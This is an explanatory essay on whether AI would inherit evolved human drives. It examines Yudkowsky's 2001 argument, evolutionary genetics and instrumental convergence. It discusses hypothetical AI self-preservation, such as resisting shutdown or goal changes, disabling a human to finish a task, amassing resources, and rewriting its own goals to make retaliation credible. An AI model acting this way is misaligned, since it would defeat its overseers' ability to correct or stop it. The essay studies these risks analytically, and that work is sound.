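# Why an AI built from source code would not inherit evolved human drives, and whether evolution is the only way to build AI

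## The argument, the objection and the terms they use

Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to rule, own things and overthrow whoever gives it orders, as ambitious humans do. Films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2* have made this idea familiar. Whether it is right depends on where such wants come from. Humans have drives, which are standing motives that act whether or not they serve another goal. For example, people who crave status still crave it when it brings them nothing else. Humans also have instincts, which are drives or reactions that natural selection built in and that nobody has to reason out, such as flinching from a fast-moving object or feeling angry after being punched.

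The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), argued that human drives are complicated products of natural selection and that a designed machine would not have them. He often heard the objection that only evolution could produce an AI, in which case the drives would evolve along with the intelligence.

### The 2001 text and its setting

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), released the work on 15 June 2001. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, though it now wants AI development to stop. The text is nearly as long as a book, and Yudkowsky asked academics and futurists to comment on it. Its list of frequently asked questions grew out of years of mailing-list debate and includes a template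 for a conversation he kept having, with blanks in square brackets for any human desire and the evolutionary reason for it.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose behaviour people would call benevolent, whatever went on inside it. He had in mind a seed AI, which is an AI designed to understand and improve its own program. In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI" and described how such an AI would improve itself. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new technology of its own. A very modest version would be a program that finds a slow step in its own reasoning code, rewrites that step, and then uses its faster reasoning to find the next one. Nobody had built a seed AI in 2001, as Yudkowsky said.

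Yudkowsky cared so much about an AI's drives because a machine that can edit its own program can also remove any restraint its makers have added. Its drives therefore matter more than its makers' prohibitions. He thought that designers who pictured a resentful human would spend their effort on the wrong safeguards.

### The argument

Yudkowsky used the example of a punch on the nose. In a human, adrenaline flows and the hands form fists before any thought takes place. A young AI would notice that something bad had happened to its nose and might conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. Yudkowsky compared punching back, seen without human instincts, to answering a fire alarm by changing one's shirt. To come up with the idea from nothing, the AI would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker was aiming at the AI as a person and not at some component, and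 that people hit less often when they expect to be hit in return.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human drives such as vengefulness, greed and the love of power are complex functional adaptations.
2. Complex functional adaptations come from natural selection.
3. Code that people design has not gone through that selection.
4. Therefore these drives are absent from designed code unless someone puts them in.

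A complex functional adaptation is a trait made of many parts that work together, which natural selection built up because it helped ancestors reproduce. The eye is the usual example, because its lens, retina and nerve are of little use without each other. Revenge also has parts, which register the injury, identify the culprit, rouse the body and limit the response to what the neighbours will tolerate, such as a counterpunch rather than a killing.

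Selection pressure assembles the parts. It is a feature of the surroundings that makes carriers of one trait leave more copies than carriers of another. A run of cold winters, for example, is a selection pressure for thick fur. The pressure for retaliation was other people, who picked on those who never hit back. The second premise depends on the genetic reasons why a trait with many parts needs a long history of such pressure.

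Yudkowsky summarized this as a rule that complex functional adaptations do not appear in source code by themselves, "just as complex dishes like pizza don't suddenly start growing on palm trees." The comparison is about likelihood. A pizza growing on a palm tree is physically possible but too unlikely to worry about, because nothing in the way a palm grows tends to produce dough, tomato and cheese in the right arrangement.

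Much of the disagreement depends on whether one starts with an empty file or a human being. Yudkowsky started with an empty file. On his account, a self-centred goal system is an addition to a mind, so an AI without one is suppressing nothing. Anyone who starts with a human being and subtracts selfishness will see the AI as a repressed creature whose real nature may break out. Yudkowsky did grant that a fault is more likely to make an AI value something inside itself, such as its own internal record of success, than to make it value a randomly chosen tadpole in a puddle. That malfunction would be worth worrying about, but it would be very different from human selfishness, which comes with pride, caution and a sense of what others will tolerate.

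The conclusion covers only drives, which need to be distinguished from instrumental goals. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. (Yudkowsky called these a "supergoal" and a "subgoal".) He imagined an AI that runs a city's traffic. Its final goal is to reduce congestion, and because it needs a certain amount of computer memory to model the traffic, keeping that memory is an instrumental goal. If a vandal pulls out a memory chip, the AI has a reason to want it back, but only until a better method makes the chip unnecessary. A human drive for possessions persists even when the possessions are no longer useful. An AI might therefore still seek resources, power or even revenge as a means to something else, and the conclusion is only that it would not want them even when they served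 no other goal.

### The objection and the reply

In Yudkowsky's template conversation, the objector says, "But you can only build AIs using evolution," and concludes that the AI will end up with exactly the instinct that humans have. If evolution were the only way to build AIs, the premise that an AI's code has no history of selection would be false for every AI that anyone could build.

Yudkowsky gave two answers. One is that evolution is not needed. In the conversation itself, he said only that he did not intend to build a seed AI that way. In his list of questions and answers, he went further and gave a flat no, arguing that an AI able to understand and improve its own design would get further than one that depended on variation and selection. In 2001 this was a forecast about a machine that did not exist, and its accuracy depends largely on the resources needed to evolve an AI.

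In his other answer, Yudkowsky grants that someone might use controlled evolution (he called it directed evolution), which means breeding programs or organisms by repeated variation and selection under a test that people choose. A grower does this by saving seed each year from the plant with the heaviest tomatoes, and a programmer does it by making a thousand slightly altered copies of a chess program, letting them play one another and copying the winners. The fitness test is the score or event that decides which variants get copied, here the weight of the tomatoes or the number of games won. Neither test rewards vengefulness, so there is no reason to expect it to evolve. Yudkowsky wrote that getting a particular human instinct out of such a process "would require exactly duplicating" the selection pressure behind it.

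"Exactly" is probably too strong. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, under similar but not identical pressures, so a rough copy of a pressure may sometimes produce a rough copy of a trait. But the breeding process still has to resemble the human past in whatever respects produced the instinct. How close the resemblance must be depends on the instinct.

The two answers are independent. Proof that only evolution can produce an AI would refute the claim that evolution is unnecessary, but the objectors would still have to show that the breeding programme contained something like tribal politics. The objection needs both steps, and the people who raised it, at least as Yudkowsky reported them, argued only that evolution is necessary.

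### "Source code" then and now

When Yudkowsky wrote that drives do not materialise in source code, he meant the instructions that programmers type. He expected people to design the first stages of an AI's mind by hand. Yudkowsky (2001) listed the steps in *Milestones for GISAI*, an August message about his plans for general intelligence and seed AI. Programmers would begin by hand-coding individual concepts, such as "three billiard balls", and work up to "three" and then "number". They would also "choreograph" the first thoughts by deciding in advance which concepts should combine and in what structure, then debugging the system until it produced that thought. The AI would form its own concepts only later. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided the design into five layers, from code at the bottom through senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation.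 In a project like this, somebody would have to write a lust for revenge into the AI, and other programmers could find it in the code.

Developers now build the leading AI systems differently. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, mostly written by humans, and then trained further to be useful. The network is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. People write the programs that carry out the calculation and the training, but they do not write the numbers, which start out random.

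Training goes like this. The program shows the network a stretch of text, say "The capital of France is", and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next word or fragment of a word). The program then looks up the word that actually came next and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word. If "Paris" got a probability of 0.20, the error is about 1.61. Then comes gradient descent, the method that changes each number in the network slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a number *w* and an error *L*, the rule in its simplest form is

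*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where ∂*L*/∂*w* measures how much the error would rise if *w* rose a little, and *η* is a small step size. After one such step "Paris" might get 0.21, and the error would drop to about 1.56. The program repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage developers train the network on sample answers, on people's ratings of its replies and on tasks that a computer can mark, and this makes helpful answers more likely.

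Any tendencies the model has, such as how it reacts to an insult, are spread through its numerical weights rather than typed in by a person. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describes such models as "grown not crafted" in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025).

This changes what the 2001 argument can show. It remains true that the typed code contains no drive for power. But the behaviour comes mostly from the learned numbers, and those took their shape from the writings of creatures that do have such drives. The words "unless someone puts them in" sounded in 2001 like a description of a reckless programmer. A training run can put things in that nobody chose. (Whether gradient descent is itself a form of selection is a separate matter.)

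Yudkowsky did notice this route. He assumed that a seed AI would have read widely in Internet archives and found thousands of hints that people hit back when attacked. In a footnote he allowed that a fairly stupid AI might take the answer "punch back" from its memories of human literature, though he thought it might just as well burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. He treated such a response as a symptom of poor understanding of context, and the rest of his argument does not depend on it. In a system trained on human text, this route is the obvious place to look for the source of human-like reactions.

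### What the argument never promised

Yudkowsky said explicitly that some worries about AI were justified, though he wrote that Hollywood "has trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". The traffic controller in his example might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It would do so without malice or fanaticism, because nothing in its goals marked running people over as bad. He also thought that breeding AIs by evolution was dangerous, though he denied that it would automatically make them humanlike.

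He has become much more alarmed over time. In the 1999 message he wrote that he was certainly not worrying about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. By 2001 he held that the harm from a failure could be arbitrarily large. In a passage from their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted on the website prometheusroot, he and Soares predict AIs "that will not hate us" but will pursue strange preferences to the point of human extinction. A critical review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions, such as how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend and whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Neither question depends on whether the AI is greedy or vengeful.

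## Evolutionary theory: why an instinct with many parts needs selection

Yudkowsky's second premise, that complex functional adaptations come from natural selection, depends on how genes spread. A mutation is a random copying error in a gene. If it helps its carriers reproduce, it tends to become more common over the generations. If it makes no difference, its frequency rises or falls by chance. If a mutation would help only in combination with another part of an adaptation, selection does not favor it until that part exists.

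### One part at a time

Something like a retaliation instinct could evolve one mutation at a time in a species that at first puts up with every attack. One mutation makes an animal thrash about when something hurts it. Thrashing is useful by itself because some attackers let go, so after enough generations nearly every member of the species thrashes. A second mutation then directs the thrashing at whatever caused the pain. This mutation would have done nothing in an animal that never thrashed, but now almost every carrier benefits, so it spreads too. A third might make the animal remember who bit it, and a fourth might restrain it when the biter is its own offspring. After many such rounds, the parts of the instinct look as if someone had planned them together, even though each one spread separately.

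The eye could have evolved in the same way, since even a simple light-sensitive patch is of some use to an animal. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) cites a 1994 model by Nilsson and Pelger in which a complex eye evolves rapidly from a primitive eyespot.

A trait with many parts is very unlikely to come together all at once. Yudkowsky (2006) illustrated this in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he published in 2008. Suppose a trait needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them, independently of the others. The chance that one animal has all ten is

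(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

so about one animal in a thousand has the working trait and the others carry useless pieces of it. Rarer genes make the odds much worse. In his blog post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* he used six genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, and the chance of having all six is one in a million. Even the lucky animal passes on only about half of its set to each of its young.

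The trait fails to spread because each gene gives its carriers so little advantage on average. Suppose the full set of ten raises an animal's number of offspring by 5%. A carrier of one of the genes gets that benefit only if it also has the other nine, which happens once in 512 cases, so the gene raises its carriers' number of offspring by only about 0.01% on average. In a population of fewer than roughly ten thousand breeding animals, chance outweighs an advantage that small. If every animal already had the other nine genes, the tenth would give its carriers the full 5%.

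Yudkowsky wrote in the post that a gene has to become nearly universal before there is much selection for a second gene that depends on it. A commenter correctly objected that the second gene can spread when only 20% of the population carries the first, as long as it does no harm in those without the first. A 5% benefit then averages out to 1%, which is still plenty for selection to work with. Two or three parts may therefore spread at the same time, but ten rare ones will not.

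The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms as products of natural selection. They had already applied this kind of reasoning to human nature in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). Sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes in every child, so they argued that machinery with many interdependent parts works reliably only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. Stomachs vary in size and shape, for example, but almost everybody has one, with the same connections. Tooby and Cosmides expected mental machinery to follow the same pattern. Differences between males and females are one exception, and commenters on Yudkowsky's post mentioned another, gene variants that help most when they are rare and so never take over.

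Yudkowsky used this universality to explain why people misjudge AI. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human with the same emotions, so they could predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. People still do this automatically with machines.

### How quickly the parts can accumulate

Population geneticists have calculated how long such traits take to arise, and the results are more complicated than the ten-gene example. In 2010, Michael Lynch and Adam Abegg published a theory of how traits that need several mutations arise when the early ones are neutral or harmful. Lynch's textbook chapter *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2022) gives a newer account of this theory.

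Take a trait that needs two mutations, the first of which is harmless and useless. In a population of *N* breeding animals, a harmless mutation that is going to reach everyone takes about 4*N* generations to do so, and about *N* copies of it exist on average along the way. Each copy picks up the second mutation with probability *µ* per generation. If the pair gives an advantage *s*, it escapes early extinction with probability of about 2*s*. The expected number of successful pairs that arise before the first mutation has reached everyone is therefore

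4*N* × *N* × *µ* × 2*s* = 8*N*²*µs*

When this number is far below 1, the population has to take the steps one after the other. With *µ* at one in a billion and *s* at one in ten thousand, the changeover happens at a population of about 1.1 million. Lynch gives effective population sizes of around ten thousand for some vertebrates and nearly a billion for some bacteria. Those bacteria can therefore acquire both mutations while the first is still rare, a process known as stochastic tunnelling, but vertebrates with populations that small mostly cannot.

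Tunnelling can be surprisingly fast if the intermediate versions are harmless and the genes stay together. For a trait that needs four mutations, the rate then depends on *µ* to the power 1.875, which is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ for the value of *µ* above, rather than on *µ*⁴, which is 10⁻³⁶. The exponent never exceeds 2, however many mutations the trait needs, because harmless intermediate versions can persist and multiply by chance until the next mutation arrives. If the intermediate versions are harmful, selection removes them quickly and the rate does depend on *µ*⁴.

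Something similar happened in a laboratory experiment that ran for more than 40,000 generations, in which one of twelve cultures of the bacterium *E. coli* gained the ability to feed on citrate. One mutation produced a weak form of the ability and may have given no advantage. While it was still rare, a second mutation in the same lineage made the uptake much stronger, and bacteria with both mutations took over. The effect of sex on the waiting time is less clear. Weissman (2010) found that a little recombination, the reshuffling of genes, can shorten it by up to several orders of magnitude, whereas Lynch describes the effect as either a minor help or a strong hindrance.

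These results show that not every part has to be useful as soon as it appears. But they give little reason to expect vengefulness to arise without selection, because in the models that produce a new advantage, selection spreads the finished combination.

A companion chapter, *Evolution of Cellular Complexity* (2022), challenges the premise in a different way by describing how parts can come to depend on each other without selection for improvement. Suppose protein B sticks to protein A and covers part of its surface. Mutations in the covered part, which would once have made A unstable, now do no harm and accumulate. Eventually A cannot work without B. This may be how RNase P, an enzyme that trims certain RNA molecules, came to have five to ten proteins in animals and fungi but only one in bacteria. Interdependent parts therefore don't prove that the whole arrangement was selected for. But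 RNase P still does its old job, only with more parts, so the process explains needless complication much better than it explains a new ability such as identifying an enemy and retaliating in proportion.

### What counts as an adaptation

Complexity can be misleading, so biologists need a test for when to credit selection. George Williams gave the classic one in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), where he urged his colleagues to use the word "adaptation" only when necessary. He wanted evidence of design for a function, which usefulness alone does not provide. For example, a fox that walks to a henhouse through fresh snow packs down a path that makes its second trip easier. The path is useful to the fox, but that doesn't show that fox paws evolved to pack snow.

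Tooby and Cosmides built on Williams when they divided the results of evolution into adaptations, by-products and noise. The whiteness of bones, for example, is a by-product, because selection acted on their rigidity and the colour came with it. A trait can thus be universal without being an adaptation. Symons (1990) argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that studies of whether a behaviour helps people reproduce today neither test nor suggest ideas about how the mind is designed.

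Some of the drives in Yudkowsky's argument pass this test better than others. Retaliation does fairly well, because the response depends on who caused the injury and on what bystanders will tolerate, which looks like machinery for discouraging attackers. The love of money does worse, because money is too recent for a complex instinct about it to have evolved. Greed for money must be an older motive, such as a liking for food stores or status, now directed at something new.

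### Reflexes before reasons

An evolved motive can outlast its usefulness. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Fitness here means success in leaving copies of one's genes. An adaptation-executer does what helped its ancestors leave copies, whether or not that helps now. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example that cheeseburgers still taste good to a person who lives on them and is short of vitamins. If taste maximized fitness, that person would begin to find lettuce delicious.

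Yudkowsky explained in 2001 why evolution could not have just given people the goal of leaving descendants and let them work out for themselves when to retaliate. The instinct to hit back is much older than general intelligence, so when it evolved, no animal could reason about whether to do it. To hit back for a reason, an animal also has to understand the whole of how deterrence works. Partial understanding doesn't change its behaviour, so selection has nothing to favour. Selection can act on a partial reflex because it at least makes the animal thrash. Yudkowsky added that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever found genes that store abstract knowledge.

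Instinctive reactions are also faster than long chains of thought, which are slow because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. This difference matters when someone is about to be punched. By the time humans could reason about the consequences of a fight, they already had these reactions, and replacing them would have taken too many simultaneous changes. People therefore have both systems, and the older one still makes drivers furious with strangers they will never see again.

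### From genomes to source code

The ten-gene calculation applies to animals that reproduce sexually, but copying a program keeps all of its parts together. A programmer can also write ten interdependent parts and switch them on at once. In reply to a comment on his post, Yudkowsky accepted that the rule does not hold for human artefacts, because people "can make large jumps through design space with many coordinated simultaneous changes." Tooby and Cosmides made the same point about engineers, who alter one part of a car and adjust the others to match.

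The more general part of the argument does apply to software. Very few of the possible arrangements of many parts do any particular job, so some process has to find one that does, and random typing errors will not. An accidental bug might crash Yudkowsky's traffic controller or make it send every car down the same street. To make it vengeful, the bug would have to add a way of recognising who had removed the memory chip, a lasting record of the offence and a wish to see that person suffer.

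Simple tendencies can arise without selection because they have few parts. One forgotten instruction can cause a memory leak, a common programming mistake that makes a program take more and more of the computer's memory without giving any back. The program is acquisitive only in a limited sense, with no envy or pride in ownership, but it can still crash the computer. A tendency can just as easily be a side effect of a program's design. A chess program that scores positions by counting pieces may keep capturing pawns when it could already have ended the game, though nobody programmed it with a desire to capture pieces for their own sake.

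Complexity also doesn't prevent a drive from being copied into software. In the comments on the LessWrong post *a primer on risks from ai*, Tim Tyler objected to the idea that complex human values are unlikely to appear in a designed machine. He pointed out that New York and the Linux operating system are complex and both exist. He was right that something almost impossible to produce by chance can still be easy to copy from someone who has it. The people who make software have these drives and could imitate one deliberately, and training on human text could pass one on by accident.

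### Inborn or learned

All of this assumes that human drives are inborn. Many critics of evolutionary psychology think that people learn much of what looks like instinct from one another. If they are right, Yudkowsky's first premise is doubtful.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that children acquire imitation, language and the ability to read other people's minds largely through social contact. She compared these skills to reading, for which skilled readers have specialised brain areas even though writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for those areas to have evolved genetically for reading. A mental mechanism can therefore be intricate and well suited to its job without genetic selection for that job. In her view, selection still shapes such mechanisms, but it acts on habits and teaching, as cultures keep and pass on the versions that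 work.

The philosopher David Buller, in *Adapting Minds* (2005), questioned the evidence for particular instincts. Evolutionary psychologists had reported that men are more likely than women to be upset more by a partner's sexual infidelity than by a partner's emotional attachment to someone else, and they attributed this to different inborn mechanisms in the two sexes. Buller proposed that both sexes have the same capacity to react to threats to a relationship but have learned different beliefs about what counts as a threat. He noted that gay men, who on average see casual sex as less of a threat to a relationship, are also less upset by it.

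Evolutionary psychologists reply that learning needs inborn machinery of its own. Tooby and Cosmides considered the claim that girls learn how to behave as girls by watching their parents. To learn this way, a girl must keep track of what each parent does, compare the two and copy her mother instead of her father, and something has to make her do this. If earlier learning makes her do it, something must have made that learning happen too, so the chain has to end in something innate. They also observed that diet can determine whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but it can't turn her into a dog. The annotated reading list *Evolutionary psychology* reports that Gary Marcus concluded in *The Birth of the Mind* that the genome can specify mental structure in detail, which critics sometimes doubt.

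The reply succeeds against the view that the mind starts out empty, which Heyes does not hold. She thinks genes give humans powerful general learning abilities, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a friendlier temperament than other apes have. The regress argument shows only that some machinery is innate, and leaves open whether it includes a desire for rank or only a general readiness to want what other people seem to want. Heyes's best cases, however, concern ways of thinking, and extending them to motives requires a further argument.

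The drive for dominance seems harder to explain by culture than the drive for possessions. Hens form pecking orders and chimpanzees compete for rank without any human to teach them. Culture clearly decides a great deal about possessions, including what is worth owning and how much is enough. Most likely, people are born with fairly crude motives and learn what to aim them at.

If that is so, the 2001 argument still holds for the inborn part, which designed code cannot inherit. An AI could learn the other part from people without sharing their ancestry, but it would have to learn more than facts. An anthropologist can spend years studying a society's contests for rank without wanting to win one, and a hand-built AI that had read about status might understand it in the same detached way. A child in that society also learns to want rank. What an AI acquires from people depends on whether its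 training only teaches it about their motives or also leads it to act on them.

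## The analysis of goals: a drive compared with a means to an end

A machine with no inherited motives still needs some goal, or it would do nothing. The means it uses to pursue that goal can look a lot like human drives. An AI traffic controller that resists losing a memory chip because it needs the chip to direct traffic behaves, at least for a while, just like one that wants to own chips for their own sake. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument mostly accept that an AI would lack a drive to own chips, but they worry that it would still need them to achieve its goals.

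### What an AI would have to know before it hit back

Yudkowsky treated the punch on the nose as the end of a chain of causes. The attacker has a motive for damaging the AI, so she decides to punch it and aims her fist at the spot where its nose is. To prevent another punch, the AI has to find a link in this chain that it can change. An AI that understands and controls only the position of its own nose will just stand somewhere else. That fails as soon as the attacker adjusts her aim, so a better-informed AI looks further back, at her decision or her motive. It might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. If told there was no good reason for the punch, it might politely ask her to stop wanting to do it.

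None of these responses hurts anybody. The AI would think of hitting back only if it saw the attacker as an opponent who, like a chess opponent, gains from whatever sets the AI back. It might not even recognise itself as the target, because the traffic controller may keep separate records of its memory, its disk space and the state of the roads. If someone removes 1 GB of the 512 GB it needs, nothing in those records marks the loss as an attack on "me" rather than on the city's traffic.

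The AI might get the idea of hitting back from game theory. In the strategy Tit for Tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other player did last. But the AI would still have to work out whether hitting back would serve its goals, which depends on how easily these particular people are deterred and how onlookers would react. Yudkowsky expected that a crowd that had just watched a machine punch a human would call for the machine to be destroyed. He suggested that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would deter people just as well.

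For the AI, hitting back is an instrumental goal. It makes sense only if more punches are likely, if the people who might throw them would be deterred, and if the response is less of a setback for the AI than the punches it prevents. If any of these conditions is not met, the AI has no reason to hit back, whereas an angry person may well do it anyway.

### Whether the AI would turn it into an instinct

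People who accepted all this often told Yudkowsky that the AI would then give itself the instinct, because instincts are faster. He answered that this speed advantage matters much less for a computer. In a tenth of a second, human neurons can take only about 20 consecutive steps, while a processor running at two billion steps a second can take 200 million. The AI needs to work out the case for retaliation only once, and then check that the reasons still apply. Yudkowsky guessed that skipping the check would save a millisecond, or between 0.01% and 1% of the response time, because most of the computation goes into moving the arm.

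Removing the check would save the AI a millisecond per encounter, but the AI would then hit people in situations where the check would have stopped it. It might save a second over a thousand encounters and then hit someone in front of the mayor, who has the whole system dismantled. Since the AI would judge the change by its current goals, it would almost certainly reject it.

This reasoning overlooks that an instinct can have advantages other than speed. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) credited Carl Shulman with a counterexample. In it, a thief can take a chip worth 1 unit to an AI, and retaliating would use up another 2 units. Retaliation would raise the AI's loss from 1 to 3, so an AI that retaliates only when it gains by doing so will let the thief go, and a thief who knows this will steal. If the AI instead rewrites its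 goals so that punishing thieves is worth more than 2 units to it, and lets everyone see the change, its threat becomes credible. The thief then stays away, and the AI never has to retaliate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described a more peaceful version, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

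An AI that did what Shulman described would have something close to a desire for revenge, without any history of natural selection. This is a real but narrow exception to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, because it requires that potential thieves can inspect the AI's goals and that threats deter them. If one of them steals anyway, the AI will insist on a punishment that leaves it worse off. The exception fits Yudkowsky's original wording, that drives are absent unless someone puts them in, because here the AI adds the drive to itself.

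### A self at the centre

Yudkowsky extended the analysis from retaliation to selfishness in general. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human instincts center on the individual who has them. People have much the same goals, except that each person's goals refer to himself or herself. A designed AI could care a great deal about the people around it and still respond to a question about its own welfare with "The welfare of what?" Parts of the AI would be useful for its goals, but it need not value them for their own sake, just as Yudkowsky used his computer for many projects without caring about it for its own sake.

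He also disputed the idea that any mind that can represent itself must come to value itself. If self-reference were the cause, he argued, the AI's goal system would value the goal system, which is only one part of the machine. Humans value the whole person because the whole person is what reproduces.

Several scientists have since made a similar case to a wider public. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he wrote that people confuse intelligence with goals because natural selection, which is competitive, gave humans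 both intelligence and a wish to dominate rivals and amass resources. He compared the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes will start carrying off cattle because they can outfly eagles.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. They supported this with examples of intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also highly intelligent, but they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Since male and female elephants differ so much, intelligence alone can't explain the wish to dominate. But the comparison covers only inborn drives, and a machine might have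 another reason to seek control.

Pinker also argued that an AI clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to misread its instructions, for example by flooding a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam. This conflicts with his main point that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that is true, an AI could understand exactly what people meant and still not want to do it.

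### Almost any goal needs a working machine

The main reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun accepts that intelligence brings no particular desires. Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It cannot play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its analysis, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a future version that preferred draughts would play less chess. Omohundro said that without careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

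*Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower may or may not resist. He pointed out that most people have a reason to file their tax returns, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. He agreed with Pinker that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and gave the example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. Even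 this AI would benefit from more computers and have a reason to remove anyone who might shut it down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise states in its summary of the theory that disabling a system stops its progress towards almost any objective.

Self-preservation of this kind differs from the human fear of death. Bostrom noted that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so an AI may not care much whether a particular copy survives, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. The chess robot could accept its own deletion if it trusted its replacement to play just as much chess. People sometimes confuse the two. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton concluded from one test of a chatbot that such systems "want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him whether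 the chatbot had a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. His reply explains why an AI would have a reason to survive, but not why it would want to survive as people do.

### The coffee robot

Zador and LeCun's article led to an argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a simplified decision problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability *p* that a human will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and with certainty if it presses it, so the best plan includes pressing the button, however small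 *p* is. Russell stressed that his robot had "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions."

Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they fight back. If pressing the button has its own probability *r* of causing failure, the robot should press it only when *r* is smaller than *p*, and in the real world *r* might be large. LeCun said that designers would build in safeguards, just as they put brakes in cars. This also works in the example, because if the coffee is worth 1 and harming a human is worth −1,000, pressing the button can never be the best plan.

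Russell answered that designers often get the objective wrong. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system with enormous influence. The example supports both of them, because Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. Facebook could do this because the system did nothing to prevent the correction. A machine with a good reason to protect its objective might be harder to correct.

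LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, arguing that otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. But an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominance, so the theory of instrumental goals doesn't predict that it would seek it. The strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much the final goal matters and how much achieving it depends on the instrumental one. Russell's robot has exactly as much reason to stay on as it has to fetch the coffee, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

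### How often staying on is the best choice

Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complained that nobody in the debate had realised they should be arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best choice, given what we believe about the AI's objective. He and his colleagues had published a mathematical treatment of this question in 2021.

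Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose any one of *n* other outcomes. Nobody knows what it values, so let the value of each outcome be an independent random draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the best. Shutdown comes out best with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so staying on is best with probability

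1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

With one alternative to shutdown this is 1/2, with three it is 3/4, and with 99 it is 99%. The AI has more options if it stays on, and the calculation gives no value to survival itself.

Turner and his colleagues reached their result by rearranging values among the outcomes. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and two alternatives in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in four of the six, or 2/3, which matches the formula for *n* = 2.

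Treating the values as random leaves out the work of the AI's makers, who will try to make it accept shutdown. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the makers manage to add 0.5 to the value of shutdown. With nine alternatives to shutdown, the probability that staying on is best then drops from 90% to about 40%, and no number of alternatives can raise it above 50%. If the values had no upper limit, enough alternatives could still outweigh the added 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the values are independent, which isn't true of every AI. One that cares only about finishing today's crossword values all outcomes equally once it is finished, so it then has nothing to gain by staying on.

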